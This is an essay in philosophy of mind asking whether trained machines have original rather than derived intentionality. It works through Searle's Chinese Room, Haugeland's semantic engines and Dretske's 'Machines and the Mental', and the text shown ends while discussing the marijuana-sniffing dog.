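# Whether learning machines acquire original rather than derived intentionality

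## What it means for a state to be about something, and to borrow its meaning

Intentionality is the property of being about something. In *Intentionality*, Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland (1987) note that a belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. Medieval philosophers coined the term from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century, claiming that intentionality distinguishes everything mental from everything physical. Despite its name, intentionality has no special connection to intending. An intention to finish an article is about the article, but so is a doubt about the article, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats intentions as one example among many.

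A printed sentence is about something because people use it that way, whereas a thought seems to be about something on its own. Since about 1980 philosophers have argued over whether a machine's inner states are more like the sentence or the thought. The question is harder when the machine has learned from its own interactions with the world, because then nobody specified what its states should respond to. On one view, the states still mean only what builders and users take them to mean. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that learning of the right kind can give a state a meaning of its own. Some philosophers doubt that even a brain's states have such meaning, and if they are right, lacking it would not distinguish machines from the people who make them.

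Suppose a forester believes that a certain oak is twelve years old. The plantation map shades the oak's plot in the color for twelve-year-old trees, and if someone fells the oak, the stump will have twelve rings. In ordinary English, the belief, the map and the rings can all "mean" that the tree is twelve. The belief and the map can be mistaken, but the rings cannot. The map also depends on a color key that people agreed on, which the rings don't need. Much of the dispute about machines is over which of these a machine's states are like.

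The belief and the map both have content, which is what a state or symbol is about, or what it presents as being the case. Content is more than the thing picked out. In an example Speaks adapts from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, yet to say that a sheep has a heart is not to say that it has kidneys. A state can also have content when its object doesn't exist, since people have believed in Poseidon. Dennett and Haugeland show that this makes aboutness an odd relation. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can hope that Jones will marry into the family without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. Causal connections are like sitting next to someone, because both things must exist and it makes no difference how anyone describes them. So a theory that builds aboutness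 out of causes still has to explain how a state can be about something that doesn't exist, and why it matters how the object is described.

### Two ways to borrow a meaning

A red octagon means that drivers must stop, and it does so because of a collective arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the sign to introduce what philosophers call derived intentionality, the aboutness that a thing has only because minds make, use or interpret it in a certain way. Not everything can be like the octagon, and Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the usual argument why. An English sentence means what it does because speakers associate it with a thought. If the thought had its meaning only because some further thought interpreted it, the same would hold of the further thought, and no meaning would ever get started. So something must have original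 intentionality, aboutness that it does not get from the aboutness of anything else. (The regress assumes that interpreting is itself a matter of thinking. Papineau escapes it by treating interpretation as action: a system interprets a state as signifying a circumstance when the state leads it to act in a way that suits that circumstance.)

"Get from" is ambiguous. In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, Horst (1996) found two readings of "derived" in the work of critics of the computational theory of mind, the theory that thinking is computation over meaningful inner symbols. The first reading concerns how a thing got its meaning. On Horst's definition, X has a semantic property P derivatively if and only if X has P, some other thing Y also has P, and Y's having P at least partly causes X to have P.

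That definition is easy to satisfy. Suppose a teacher believes that whales are mammals and tells a child who thought they were fish, and the child comes to believe it. The child's belief has the content that whales are mammals, the teacher's belief has the same content, and the child's belief has that content partly because the teacher's does. All three conditions hold, so the child's belief is causally derived. Most of what anyone knows about history or geography is causally derived by the same standard.

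Yet the child's belief means what it does even if nobody goes on interpreting the child. The teacher can die, forget the lesson, or decide that whales are fish, and the child will still believe that whales are mammals. The meaning of the plantation map, by contrast, depends on how people read it. If the foresters adopt a new color key, the same patch of ink comes to mean that the trees are thirty years old. A meaning can therefore exist because of someone else's intentions without consisting in anyone's use or interpretation.

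As Dennett and Haugeland observe, what a belief is about determines which belief it is, so the child never had an earlier version of the belief that lacked content. I therefore doubt the objection that the teacher caused the child to have the belief but did not cause the belief to have its content. And if the child learned the very concept of a mammal from the same lesson, the teacher plainly helped create a new meaning.

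On the second reading, a thing's meaning consists in someone's using or interpreting it. Horst's own second reading is similar but concerns the word "meaningful". Aristotle noticed that "healthy" has different senses for food and people, since healthy food is food that promotes the health of bodies. If "meaningful" works the same way, then calling a symbol meaningful is an indirect way of saying what some thinker does with it, and explaining thought by inner symbols is circular. Horst considered this objection far more damaging than the causal one, though nobody had yet developed it in full. The claim about what a symbol's meaning consists in does not depend on the claim about the word. Someone could use "means" in the same sense for thoughts and maps and still hold that the map's meaning consists in what foresters do with it.

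Dennett and Haugeland give a good example of meaning that consists in use. A drink machine built in the United States goes into a certain internal state when it accepts a quarter. Its owners ship it to Panama, where it goes into the same state when it accepts a quarter-balboa, a coin that American mints struck from the same stock. A quarter-balboa that triggers the state in the United States is a slug that the machine has wrongly accepted, and so is an American quarter that triggers it in Panama. What counts as a mistake has changed with the owners' purposes, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

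This second kind of borrowing is the one that matters for machines. An engineer's intentions certainly help cause whatever meaning a robot's states have, but the teacher's intentions helped cause the child's belief in the same way. A critic who wants to class the robot with the coin detector must also show that the meaning of its states consists in what engineers or users do with them.

### Original, intrinsic and as-if

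Original and intrinsic intentionality are worth distinguishing, although philosophers often use the terms interchangeably and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* list both as names for underived meaning. Intrinsic intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on an observer's interpretation. The child's belief about whales has intrinsic intentionality, but if causes count, it is not original, because it came from the teacher's belief. The two also differ if causes don't count. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory of mind, held that beliefs inherit their content from symbols in the head. On that view, the symbols have original intentionality and the beliefs do not, although no observer interprets either.

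In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle prefers the word "intrinsic" and explains it with three remarks about thirst. A person who has had nothing to drink all day is thirsty, and the conscious feeling, which involves a desire to drink, has intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" literally means that the speaker is very thirsty, but it borrows that meaning from the way French speakers use it, so its intentionality is derived. A lawn that nobody has watered for a week is "thirsty" only as a figure of speech. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality at all. Similarly, the numerals on a thermostat's dial have derived meaning, while talk of the thermostat "perceiving" the cold is, for Searle, merely as-if.

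Searle argues that without the distinction, everything would have a mind. A falling stone, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the center of the earth and were following a rule about how fast to get there. This shows that we need some line between literal and figurative ascriptions of mental states, but it gives little help in deciding which kind applies in a new case. Searle admits to being unsure about grasshoppers and fleas.

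Searle's word "intrinsic" can also mislead, because in ordinary speech it is the opposite of "relational". The moon has its mass intrinsically, for example, but it is a satellite only in relation to the earth. Searle just means "the real thing", as opposed to the as-if and the derived. His definition therefore does not rule out a theory on which a state's content depends on its history or surroundings, though he himself rejects contents that involve relations to objects outside the mind. He is less clear about "derived", which he describes as "the result of somebody else's uses of or attitudes toward the thing". "Result" suggests the causal reading, while "uses" and "attitudes" suggest the other. Horst, going by Searle's earlier writings, thought Searle probably meant the causal one.

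### Why an indicator cannot be wrong

The oak's rings are an indicator, a state that reliably occurs when some condition holds. Philosophers also call this natural meaning. Explaining Dretske's view in *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) states the requirement that the indicator would not have occurred if the condition had not held. This dependence can be local. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighborhood where only visitors press the button, but not where animals regularly press it too.

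Suppose the weather one year is so bad that the oak adds no ring, and it has only eleven rings when it is twelve years old. If trees in that wood can skip a year, eleven rings never indicated eleven years there, so the rings do not misrepresent the tree's age. A sign that can occur without a condition does not indicate that condition, and so cannot indicate it falsely. If a person counts the rings and concludes that the tree is eleven, the mistake is in the person's belief.

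What an indicator indicates does not depend on interpreters. Course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, *Robot Intentionality IV*, attribute to Dretske the view that a compass is about north in a weak sense just by indicating magnetic north, and that causal relations generally carry this thin sort of original intentionality. If so, a state can easily have aboutness that is not borrowed. It is harder for a state to misrepresent, that is, to present something as so when it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that many philosophers think whatever cannot misrepresent does not represent at all.

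Causes alone do not explain how a state can be in error. Suppose the sight of a dog causes some state in a person's head, and so does the sight of a fox in poor light. We would naturally say that the state means "dog" and the fox caused a mistake, but the causal facts are equally consistent with the state meaning "dog or fox" and being correct both times. Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem. Counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance, excludes the fox. It does not exclude the image of a dog on the retina, which is part of the causal path in those conditions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several further proposals and reports that none is generally accepted.

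The usual remedy is to appeal to function, meaning what a state is supposed to do rather than what it happens to do. If the state's function is to occur when a dog is present, it fails when it occurs in front of a fox, just as a heart fails when it does not pump. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. Almost all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, but fertilizing eggs is still their function. Papineau applies this to vervet monkeys, which have a separate alarm call for eagles and look up when they hear it. Even if clouds and airplanes set off most of these calls, he argues, the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up benefits the monkeys only when there is an eagle. Most of the calls would then be false, which is impossible for an indicator.

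Theories of this family are called teleosemantics, and on these theories, whether a state's meaning is borrowed depends on where its function comes from. The metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature, and Stich notes that on Dretske's account it also represents the temperature, because the designer gave it the function of indicating it. Its errors are therefore errors by the designer's standard. The monkeys' calls got their function from natural selection, without a designer. Dretske added learning as another source of functions, through a process he called recruitment, in which an indicator gains control over a movement because of what it indicates. None of these accounts will satisfy philosophers who trace original intentionality to consciousness, and Papineau, who disagrees with those philosophers, says there are many of them.

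### Written rules and adjusted weights

The designer of a programmed device writes the rule it follows. A heating controller, for example, turns the heater on below eighteen degrees because its designer chose that temperature. Nobody writes the rule for a trained device, which is typically a neural network. It computes its output from its input using a large set of numerical weights, which usually start out random. A training procedure feeds it examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Alternatively, the procedure lets the device act and shifts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. After enough rounds, some inner state may occur whenever there is a dog in the picture. People still choose the examples, the rewards and the procedure, but no one chose that state to respond to dogs, and perhaps no one knows that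 it does.

Those choices put human purposes into the causal history of every trained state, much as the teacher's purposes are in the history of the child's belief. It is a separate question whether training also gives the state a function of its own or only passes on the function the trainers had in mind, and the answer affects what would count as the state being wrong. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same difficulty in practice. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* compares them to philosophers who ask what a collection of atoms represents, and who began, as many of these researchers do, with information and causation. A state that correlates with dogs in every test may still respond to a fox later, and the correlation alone gives no reason to call that response an error.

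## 1980–1985: Searle and Haugeland on the borrowed meaning of computer symbols

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers as a person would, although the story leaves this out. It can do so because the programmers supplied general information about restaurants. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used these programs to attack a view he called strong AI. On that view, a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story, and its program explains how people understand stories too. (He did not attribute the view to Schank himself.)

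### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are just squiggles to him. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching characters by shape and handing certain ones back. He does not know that these people call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program and the characters he hands back answers. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that his answers look just like a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English. His answers look equally good from outside in both languages, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

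The man does everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. So running the program cannot be enough for understanding. Lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, SIUE's *Searle*, give the more formal version of the argument roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal: they specify what to do with symbols by the symbols' shapes alone (syntax).
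2. Minds have contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The man in the room is supposed to be a case of the right syntax without the semantics. The SIUE notes also give the more general reason that the same formal system can be interpreted in endlessly many ways, so its form cannot determine what its symbols mean.

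The words "by themselves" limit Searle's conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes as a narrow one about what programming a computer can achieve. Searle accepts that some machines can think, because he counts brains as machines. He says that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could also think, and that Martians might do so with a different chemistry. He claims that certain brain processes suffice for intentionality, and infers that anything else capable of producing it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He calls this inference trivial. It is trivial if "equal" means equally able to produce intentionality, but then it doesn't help us tell which machines qualify.

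On this account, whatever meaning a computer's symbols have comes from people. When someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" and the machine prints "4", the 4 stands for a number only to the programmer and the user. Similarly, Searle thinks we say that automatic doors "know" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. The borrowed meaning doesn't affect what the machine does. In Searle's Chinese room, the characters are about hamburgers to the people outside, but the man inside would hand back the same ones if they were about tax law.

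AI researchers often replied that the man is only part of a system, along with the rules and the scraps of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by having the man memorize everything and work outdoors. The system is then part of the man, so Searle concluded that if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either. This inference is shaky, because a part can understand something that the whole does not, as an oboist may understand French although her orchestra doesn't. But Searle is right that the reply gives little reason to think the system understands, beyond the fact that its answers are good, and the dispute is over whether good answers are enough.

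### The robot reply, and a robot that learns

Because Schank's programs had no contact with restaurants, researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. They thought such a robot, which could see, walk around, hammer nails and eat, would have genuine understanding. Searle first points out that this reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then puts the man inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still only matches squiggles. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

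Searle did not discuss learning robots separately, but his answer extends easily to them. Suppose the man also keeps a ledger of numbers, and the rules tell him to change some of them whenever a certain character arrives. The character arrives just after the robot burns its hand, and the changes make the robot less likely to repeat what it did. After a few months the robot keeps away from hot stoves, although nobody wrote a rule about stoves. The man doesn't know that any of his squiggles relate to stoves. A learning procedure is a program, so if running a program never produces understanding, running a learning procedure doesn't either. Searle later made a similar case against neural networks.

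The man's ignorance proves less here than it did in the original room. There, Searle was attacking the claim that running the program is enough for understanding, and the man ran the whole program. Someone who thinks the robot's state is about stoves because of the robot's history with stoves is not making that claim, since the same program could run in a robot that had never encountered a stove. We also have no reason to expect the man to know what the state is about, because he is doing the job of the robot's circuits, and nobody thinks a person's nerve cells must know about stoves for the person to know about them.

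Searle answered more directly in his reply to commentators on his article. Even if the symbol for egg foo yung is causally connected to egg foo yung, he wrote, the man has no way of knowing this, so the connection adds no meaning. But if the man had a rule to pass the salt whenever someone held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant, and Searle agreed that he would then be starting to learn Chinese. So Searle thinks a symbol has meaning only if the agent can connect it with what it stands for. A theory that explains content by causes or functions rejects that requirement, since it aims to explain what such knowledge consists in. The robot reply fails if Searle's requirement is correct, but the thought experiment assumes the requirement without establishing it.

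Searle also considers a robot with a simulated human brain whose behavior nobody could distinguish from a person's. He agrees it would be rational to attribute intentionality to the robot as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behavior, he says, we would stop doing so and regard it as an ingenious dummy. We attribute intentionality to dogs because we can't make sense of their behavior otherwise and can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. If a robot learns, however, its program only partly explains its behavior. To explain why it avoids stoves, for example, we also have to mention the stoves that burned it.

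### Whether a computer has symbols at all

In 1980 Searle assumed that a computer at least has syntax. About ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that even this is a mistake. A carburetor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer just needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, such as two voltages or the positions of gates that cats pull open. Searle argues that by this definition everything is a computer. Even the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program.

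Searle thinks a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the right causal relations among the states. His deeper objection is that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass. A voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as one. He concludes that physics does not determine syntax, and he presents this as a separate argument from the Chinese Room, which was that syntax does not guarantee meaning. If he is right, a computer's symbols depend on people even to be symbols.

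This makes his answer to the robot reply harder to defend. If the program exists only relative to an observer, then it is the robot's physical states, which the camera affects, that drive its arms. Those states change during training whether or not anyone calls them 0s and 1s. A premise about what programs can't do by themselves does not settle whether such states are about anything. Searle could still deny that they are, but he would need a reason that concerns the physical machine. His reason is that the machine lacks the causal powers of a brain, and he says it is an empirical question which other materials could have them.

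### Fifteen tokens and a trillion readings

In the same address Searle complains that people talk about "semantic engines" as if these were like gasoline engines. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) had explained the term, which is Dennett's. The essay introduced *Mind Design*, an anthology that also reprinted Searle's article.

Haugeland starts with formal systems, which he compares to games in which players move tokens according to rules. In one version of peg solitaire, a player jumps one peg over another and removes the jumped peg, trying to leave a single peg in the center. The game could also be played with marbles, or with helicopters on a big enough board. Haugeland also describes a game with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets that is formally the same game. Nothing outside the game is relevant to it, including anything its tokens might mean. A computer is a formal system that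 makes its own moves.

Tokens can also have an interpretation, a systematic specification of what they mean. If a system's starting tokens are all true under some interpretation, and its rules lead only from truths to truths, then a machine that follows those rules will produce only truths, even though it operates purely on shapes. A semantic engine is an automatic formal system with an interpretation under which it consistently makes sense, and truth is the simplest way of making sense.

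So Haugeland agrees with Searle that tokens considered formally mean nothing, but he does not think that people can therefore assign them whatever meanings they like. He imagines finding a machine that prints strings of ordinary arithmetical signs, such as those in the left column below. Read in the usual way, they are nonsense. But there are fifteen signs, ten digits and five others, and someone could shuffle the usual meanings among them in 15 × 14 × 13 × … × 1 ways, or about 1.3 trillion. The other columns show how the strings read under two of Haugeland's reassignments.

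| The machine prints | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

In the second scheme, "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two, so the top line reads 1 + 1 = 2. Both schemes produce strings that look like equations, but these are all false under the first scheme and all true under the second.

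Haugeland argues that the second scheme is not arbitrary, even though nothing about the shape of "5" makes "plus" a better reading than "divided by". Almost all alternatives yield gibberish, so a scheme that yields truths is a rare discovery. It also lets people predict what the machine will do. Suppose the machine has printed "7 4 0 1" and has one sign to go. Under the second scheme, this reads "9 − 6 =", so the next sign should be the one for three, which is "×". Under the first scheme, it reads "1 × 4 =", which is no help because the machine's equations are randomly false under that scheme. Finally, Haugeland holds that to interpret something is to make sense of it, so a scheme that constantly produces wild falsehoods fails as an interpretation.

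This is a good reply to some of Searle's claims. In 1980 Searle claimed that nothing prevents people from treating what goes in and out of a stomach as information. But a scheme that reads digestion as a conversation in Chinese will almost certainly produce the equivalent of "9 ÷ 9 = 8". The WordStar wall also fails the prediction test, because no one can match the wall's next molecular movement with WordStar's next step without already knowing what WordStar does next.

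However, more than one reading fits the machine's output. Suppose we take the second scheme and read each whole number as that power of two, so that "3" means eight. We also read "plus" as multiplication and "minus" as division. Then "1 + 1 = 2" means that two times two is four, and "8 − 4 = 3 + 1" means that 256 divided by 16 equals 8 times 2. "Times" and "divided by" need stranger readings. For "times", we write the second number as a power of two and raise the first number to the same exponent. Since "4" now stands for 2⁴, "12 × 4 = 48" means that 2¹² raised to the fourth power is 2⁴⁸. For "divided by", we take the corresponding root, so "9 = 27 ÷ 3" means that 2⁹ is the cube root of 2²⁷. All four statements are true under this reading. It is not among the trillion, because it introduces new meanings instead of shuffling the old ones, but it fits the output just as well. The pattern of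 a machine's output therefore rules out most readings but does not narrow them to one, so the puzzle does not refute the premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics.

Haugeland's account of making sense also includes connections with the world, which further narrow the acceptable interpretations. If a device attached to the machine regularly adds a certain token when a rabbit runs past, an interpretation on which the token reports a flaming giraffe is probably defective. Similarly, if the machine acts whenever a certain token appears, an interpretation of that token as a decision should fit the action. Conversation adds further conditions. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is false but makes more sense than an irrelevant truth about arithmetic. Haugeland knows of no satisfactory theory of what making sense is, and he calls this one of the deepest problems for cognitive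 science.

Symbols could have only one correct reading and still have a borrowed meaning. The scholars who deciphered Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece, discovered rather than chose what the tablets meant, but the tablets had that meaning only because scribes had used the signs in a certain way. So the number puzzle shows that a machine's symbols need not mean whatever an observer likes, but it doesn't show that their meaning is the machine's own.

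### The hollow shell

Haugeland takes up that question near the end of the essay, where he separates two ways of arguing that semantic engines cannot be intelligent. In the "hollow shell" strategy, the critic says that such a machine doesn't really understand, however well it acts as if it does, because it lacks some further thing, X. In the "poor substitute" strategy, the critic says that the machine will never act that well. Haugeland compares them to two complaints about making wine from coal tar. The first is that no drink made from coal tar is wine, however it tastes, and the second is that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine.

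Haugeland's most obvious candidate for X is consciousness. He admits that cognitive science explains almost nothing about it, but he thinks the same is true of everyone else's theories. So it is hard to be sure that understanding requires consciousness, or that a large and sophisticated semantic engine would lack it.

Another candidate for what computers lack is original intentionality. Critics who choose it say that a computer's tokens, like smoke signals, have only the meaning that we give them. Haugeland questions this charge, asking what original intentionality requires and how anyone knows that computers can't have it. Leaving magic aside, he says, it must depend on a thing's structure or dispositions in relation to its environment. If a robot always acted intelligently and responded to questions and challenges, it is hard to see how its structure and dispositions could be the wrong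 ones. We attribute the opinions in a book to its author partly because the book pays no attention to them. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them in response to counterevidence, which suggests that they would be its own.

Revising an opinion in this way involves some standard of error, and the standard seems to belong to the robot. The coin detector that is moved to Panama has no such standard of its own, because its owners' purposes alone decide what counts as a mistake. But Haugeland infers structure from behavior too quickly. Searle thinks the relevant structure is biological, and good behavior does not show that a robot has the right biology or anything equivalent to it. Others might think that the robot's past matters, but Haugeland's test concerns only how the robot is now disposed to act, so a robot fresh from the factory could pass it as easily as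 one that had learned everything it knew.

The last candidate is caring. A critic might say that a system can't mean anything unless what it says, believes and aims for matters to it. Haugeland thinks this idea appeals largely because of the popular picture of computers as cold calculators, and the accuracy of that picture is what is in dispute. If cognitive science is right, people are semantic engines too, so some semantic engines do care about things. And if a robot seemed sympathetic, ambitious or embarrassed in the right circumstances, it would be hard to insist that it was just unfeeling metal, especially if it seemed hurt to hear this. Here too the critic needs an independent test for the missing inner quality.

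Haugeland doubted all three versions of the hollow shell strategy, but he was not convinced that computers could think either. He considered the poor substitute strategy much more likely to succeed. Computers did best where the relevant considerations were few and well defined, as in formal games, and everyday common sense might not be like that. In 1981 he regarded this as an open question for experiment.

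### Where Haugeland and Searle part

Haugeland wrote one of the commentaries published alongside Searle's article. He imagined a woman who speaks Chinese and whose neurons have a thin coating that prevents them from firing. A creature he called Searle's demon makes up for this by stimulating each neuron as if it had been fired in the normal way. Haugeland argued that she would still understand Chinese, although her neurons would no longer have the right causal powers. The demon would have those powers but understand only English. Searle called the argument genuinely original but replied that the neurons still have the right powers and just need some help.

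This reply makes it harder to say what the powers are, since they apparently don't include a neuron's ability to set off the next one unaided. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, defends Searle and tries to identify them. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with microchips that have the same inputs and outputs. He thinks Searle would accept that the person's intentional states survive, because the chips preserve the actual causal relations, but not that a program describing what the chips do has intentional states. This distinction is reasonable, but a running computer also has actual causal relations. Whitmer grants that we may not know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and without knowing that, it is hard to say which causal relations a robot would need.

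In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), Haugeland presents and then resolves a paradox about mechanical reasoning. One half of the paradox is that what it is reasonable to do with symbols depends on what they mean, so a device that pays no attention to meanings cannot be reasoning. On its own, this half resembles Searle's view, but Haugeland treats it as a difficulty to overcome. In 1980, Searle had attacked the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that thermostats have beliefs. In his *Review of John Haugeland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy quotes this half of the paradox and asks whether a pocket calculator pays attention to the meanings of numbers. He holds that requiring attention to meanings at every step leads to an infinite regress, so at some point the logic must be built into the machinery. That seems right, and it applies to brains too.

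In another passage that McCarthy quotes, Haugeland describes the idea that thinking is computation as a substantive claim about the world that could be false, so he did not think logic alone could settle whether machines understand. Searle, by contrast, thought he had refuted the strong version of the idea by argument alone. McCarthy, unlike Haugeland, compares the idea to an open conjecture in mathematics. He considered himself a booster of AI and thought Haugeland had misunderstood the field's aims, but he praised Haugeland's book as fair and noted that it reached no definite verdict on whether AI is philosophically sound.

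In a later interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland was more specific about what a machine would have to care about. He proposed that responsibility is the defining feature of human intelligence. A responsible agent can distinguish what others tell it to do from what it ought to do, and it abandons a theory that conflicts with observation. This is a stricter test for learning machines than the one from 1981. A network that adjusts its weights to match its trainers' answers does revise its states when they turn out wrong, but only in the sense that they differ from what the trainers wanted.

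## 1985: Dretske's address "Machines and the Mental"

Searle's case against computers depends on what a man in a room would understand. Fred Dretske agreed that computers don't think, but he wanted to describe what they lack in terms of causes rather than anyone's inner sense of understanding. In *Machines and the mental*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Dretske (1985) argued that a machine may well contain states that mean something, but that their meaning never explains what the machine does.

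Dretske did not think the problem with computers was merely that they lack certain skills. He couldn't speak Turkish, and this didn't make him any less of a thinker. Nor did he think the problem was a lack of feeling. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, quotes his remark that we don't deny people the capacity to love because they can't do calculus. It would be just as odd to deny that a computer understands stories because it never has indigestion.

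Dretske also saw that if a pocket calculator really adds, it has one mental ability, and there is no obvious reason why later machines shouldn't have more. A year after the address, in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) denied that computers do arithmetic at all. He argued that they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers, so the person at the keyboard does the sum, using the computer as an instrument.

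### What a symbol means to the machine

Dretske held that to understand what a system is doing with its symbols, we need to know what they mean to the system itself, not just how people interpret them. He required at least that some of the symbols be actual signs of what they stand for. If someone types "dogs are animals" into a database on a machine with no camera or microphone, no dog has ever affected how the machine uses the word "dog". By contrast, a state that indicated a nearby dog would have what Dretske called an intrinsic meaning.

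Hauser took the lack of such connections to be Dretske's whole complaint against computers, and he raised two objections. The first was that Helen Keller was deaf and blind, yet it would be absurd to say that most of the words in her books meant nothing to her. The second was that his calculator, Cal, also has no eyes but can count key presses. If correlations with the world are enough for meaning, Cal should be able to mean numbers by its numerals.

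Keller isn't much of a problem for Dretske, who asked only that some symbols have these connections. She could feel, taste and smell, so some of hers did. Cal isn't a good counterexample, because Dretske doesn't claim that correlation is enough. His main example is about a creature that has the right correlations and still, he says, doesn't think.

### The dog that smells marijuana

Dretske considers a dog that police have trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in luggage. When marijuana is nearby, a state occurs in the dog's brain that makes its tail wag. An officer who sees this comes to believe that there is marijuana in the bag. Dretske asks whether the dog believes this too.

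Dretske denies that the dog has a belief about marijuana, though there is a fair case that it does, since it has an inner sign of marijuana that controls its behavior. According to Beckermann's 1989 reply to the address, *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Dretske thinks the dog has the senses to detect marijuana but not the cognitive abilities to form a belief about it.

His reason is that a cause can have a meaning that makes no difference to its effects. Suppose a key engraved with the word "cellar" opens the cellar door. It would open the door just as well if the engraving read "attic". Dretske thinks the state of the dog's brain is like the key. It means that marijuana is present, and it moves the tail, but its meaning doesn't explain why the tail moves. When Dretske smells marijuana and wags his finger, by contrast, his finger moves because his inner state means that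 marijuana is present. He grants that the dog's state has the same content as his own, but in the dog's case, he says, "it isn't this content that wags the tail".

Dretske says that the same difference separates machines from their users, and robots from the people they replace. Searle and Haugeland had discussed whether a computer's symbols have any meaning beyond what people give them. Dretske allows that a detector's states can have such meaning, because they are indicators, but he denies that this meaning influences what the detector does.

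### The doorbell

It may seem that no meaning could pass this test, even in people. An inner state indicates marijuana because states of that kind correlate with marijuana across many occasions. But a muscle responds only to the nerve impulses that reach it now, so it is hard to see how the correlation could move a finger.

Dretske first answers that causes can be abstract. If a basketball and a bowling ball are placed on opposite sides of a balance, the difference in their weights tips the beam. That difference is a relation between the balls, not a third object on the scales, but it still causes the tilt. The comparison only partly fits, because both balls are pressing on the balance now, whereas most of the occasions that make up a correlation are over.

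His second example deals with this better. Suppose a woman moves into a house and hears a bell she doesn't recognize. At first she does nothing about it, but she notices over the next few weeks that somebody is at the door whenever it rings, and after that she gets up to answer it. The bell sounds the same as on the first day, and it presumably has the same initial effect on her hearing. What has changed is which nerve cells this effect goes on to activate, including the ones that control her muscles. They changed because she was exposed to the correlation between the bell and visitors, and this correlation is what makes the bell mean that someone is at the door. Dretske concludes that the sign's meaning has made a difference to how she processes the sign. (He says that the exposure can also be indirect. Hearing about the bell from a neighbor would presumably count.)

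The ringing explains why she gets up at this moment, while the past correlation explains why ringing makes her get up at all. Dretske later used the term "structuring cause" for a fact that explains a system's wiring in this way.

The doorbell example also helps with an objection from Dietrich (1990), who doubted in *Computationalism* that it makes sense to say a system understands its own symbols. He argued that if understanding a symbol always takes further symbols, there is a regress like the one about thoughts that interpret thoughts. He suspected that philosophers who speak of such understanding are thinking of consciousness or the self, although he noted that Dretske meant to keep intentionality separate from consciousness. The regress is a problem if a symbol needs an inner reader, but nobody inside the woman reads the state that the bell produces. On Dretske's account, that state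 means something to her because its meaning helps explain what she does.

Dietrich also argued that symbols already mean something to ordinary computers. To evaluate "x + 1", a machine has to look up what "x" stands for. It returns "7" if it finds "6" and "10" if it finds "9", so what "x" stands for affects what the machine does. However, as Dietrich pointed out, "x" stands for another symbol in the machine, a numeral such as "6", and not for a number or anything else outside it. Dretske wanted at least some connections with the world.

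### Why the trained dog is on the wrong side

If Dretske is right about the doorbell, it is hard to see why he groups the dog with the machines. The police trained the dog to wag its tail at marijuana by exposing it to the smell and rewarding it for the right response, and as a result the smell came to activate different nerve cells. Much the same happened to the woman with the doorbell. Beckermann makes the same point about a dog that has learned to run to its food when a bell rings. By Dretske's own analysis, the meaning of the bell determines what that dog does.

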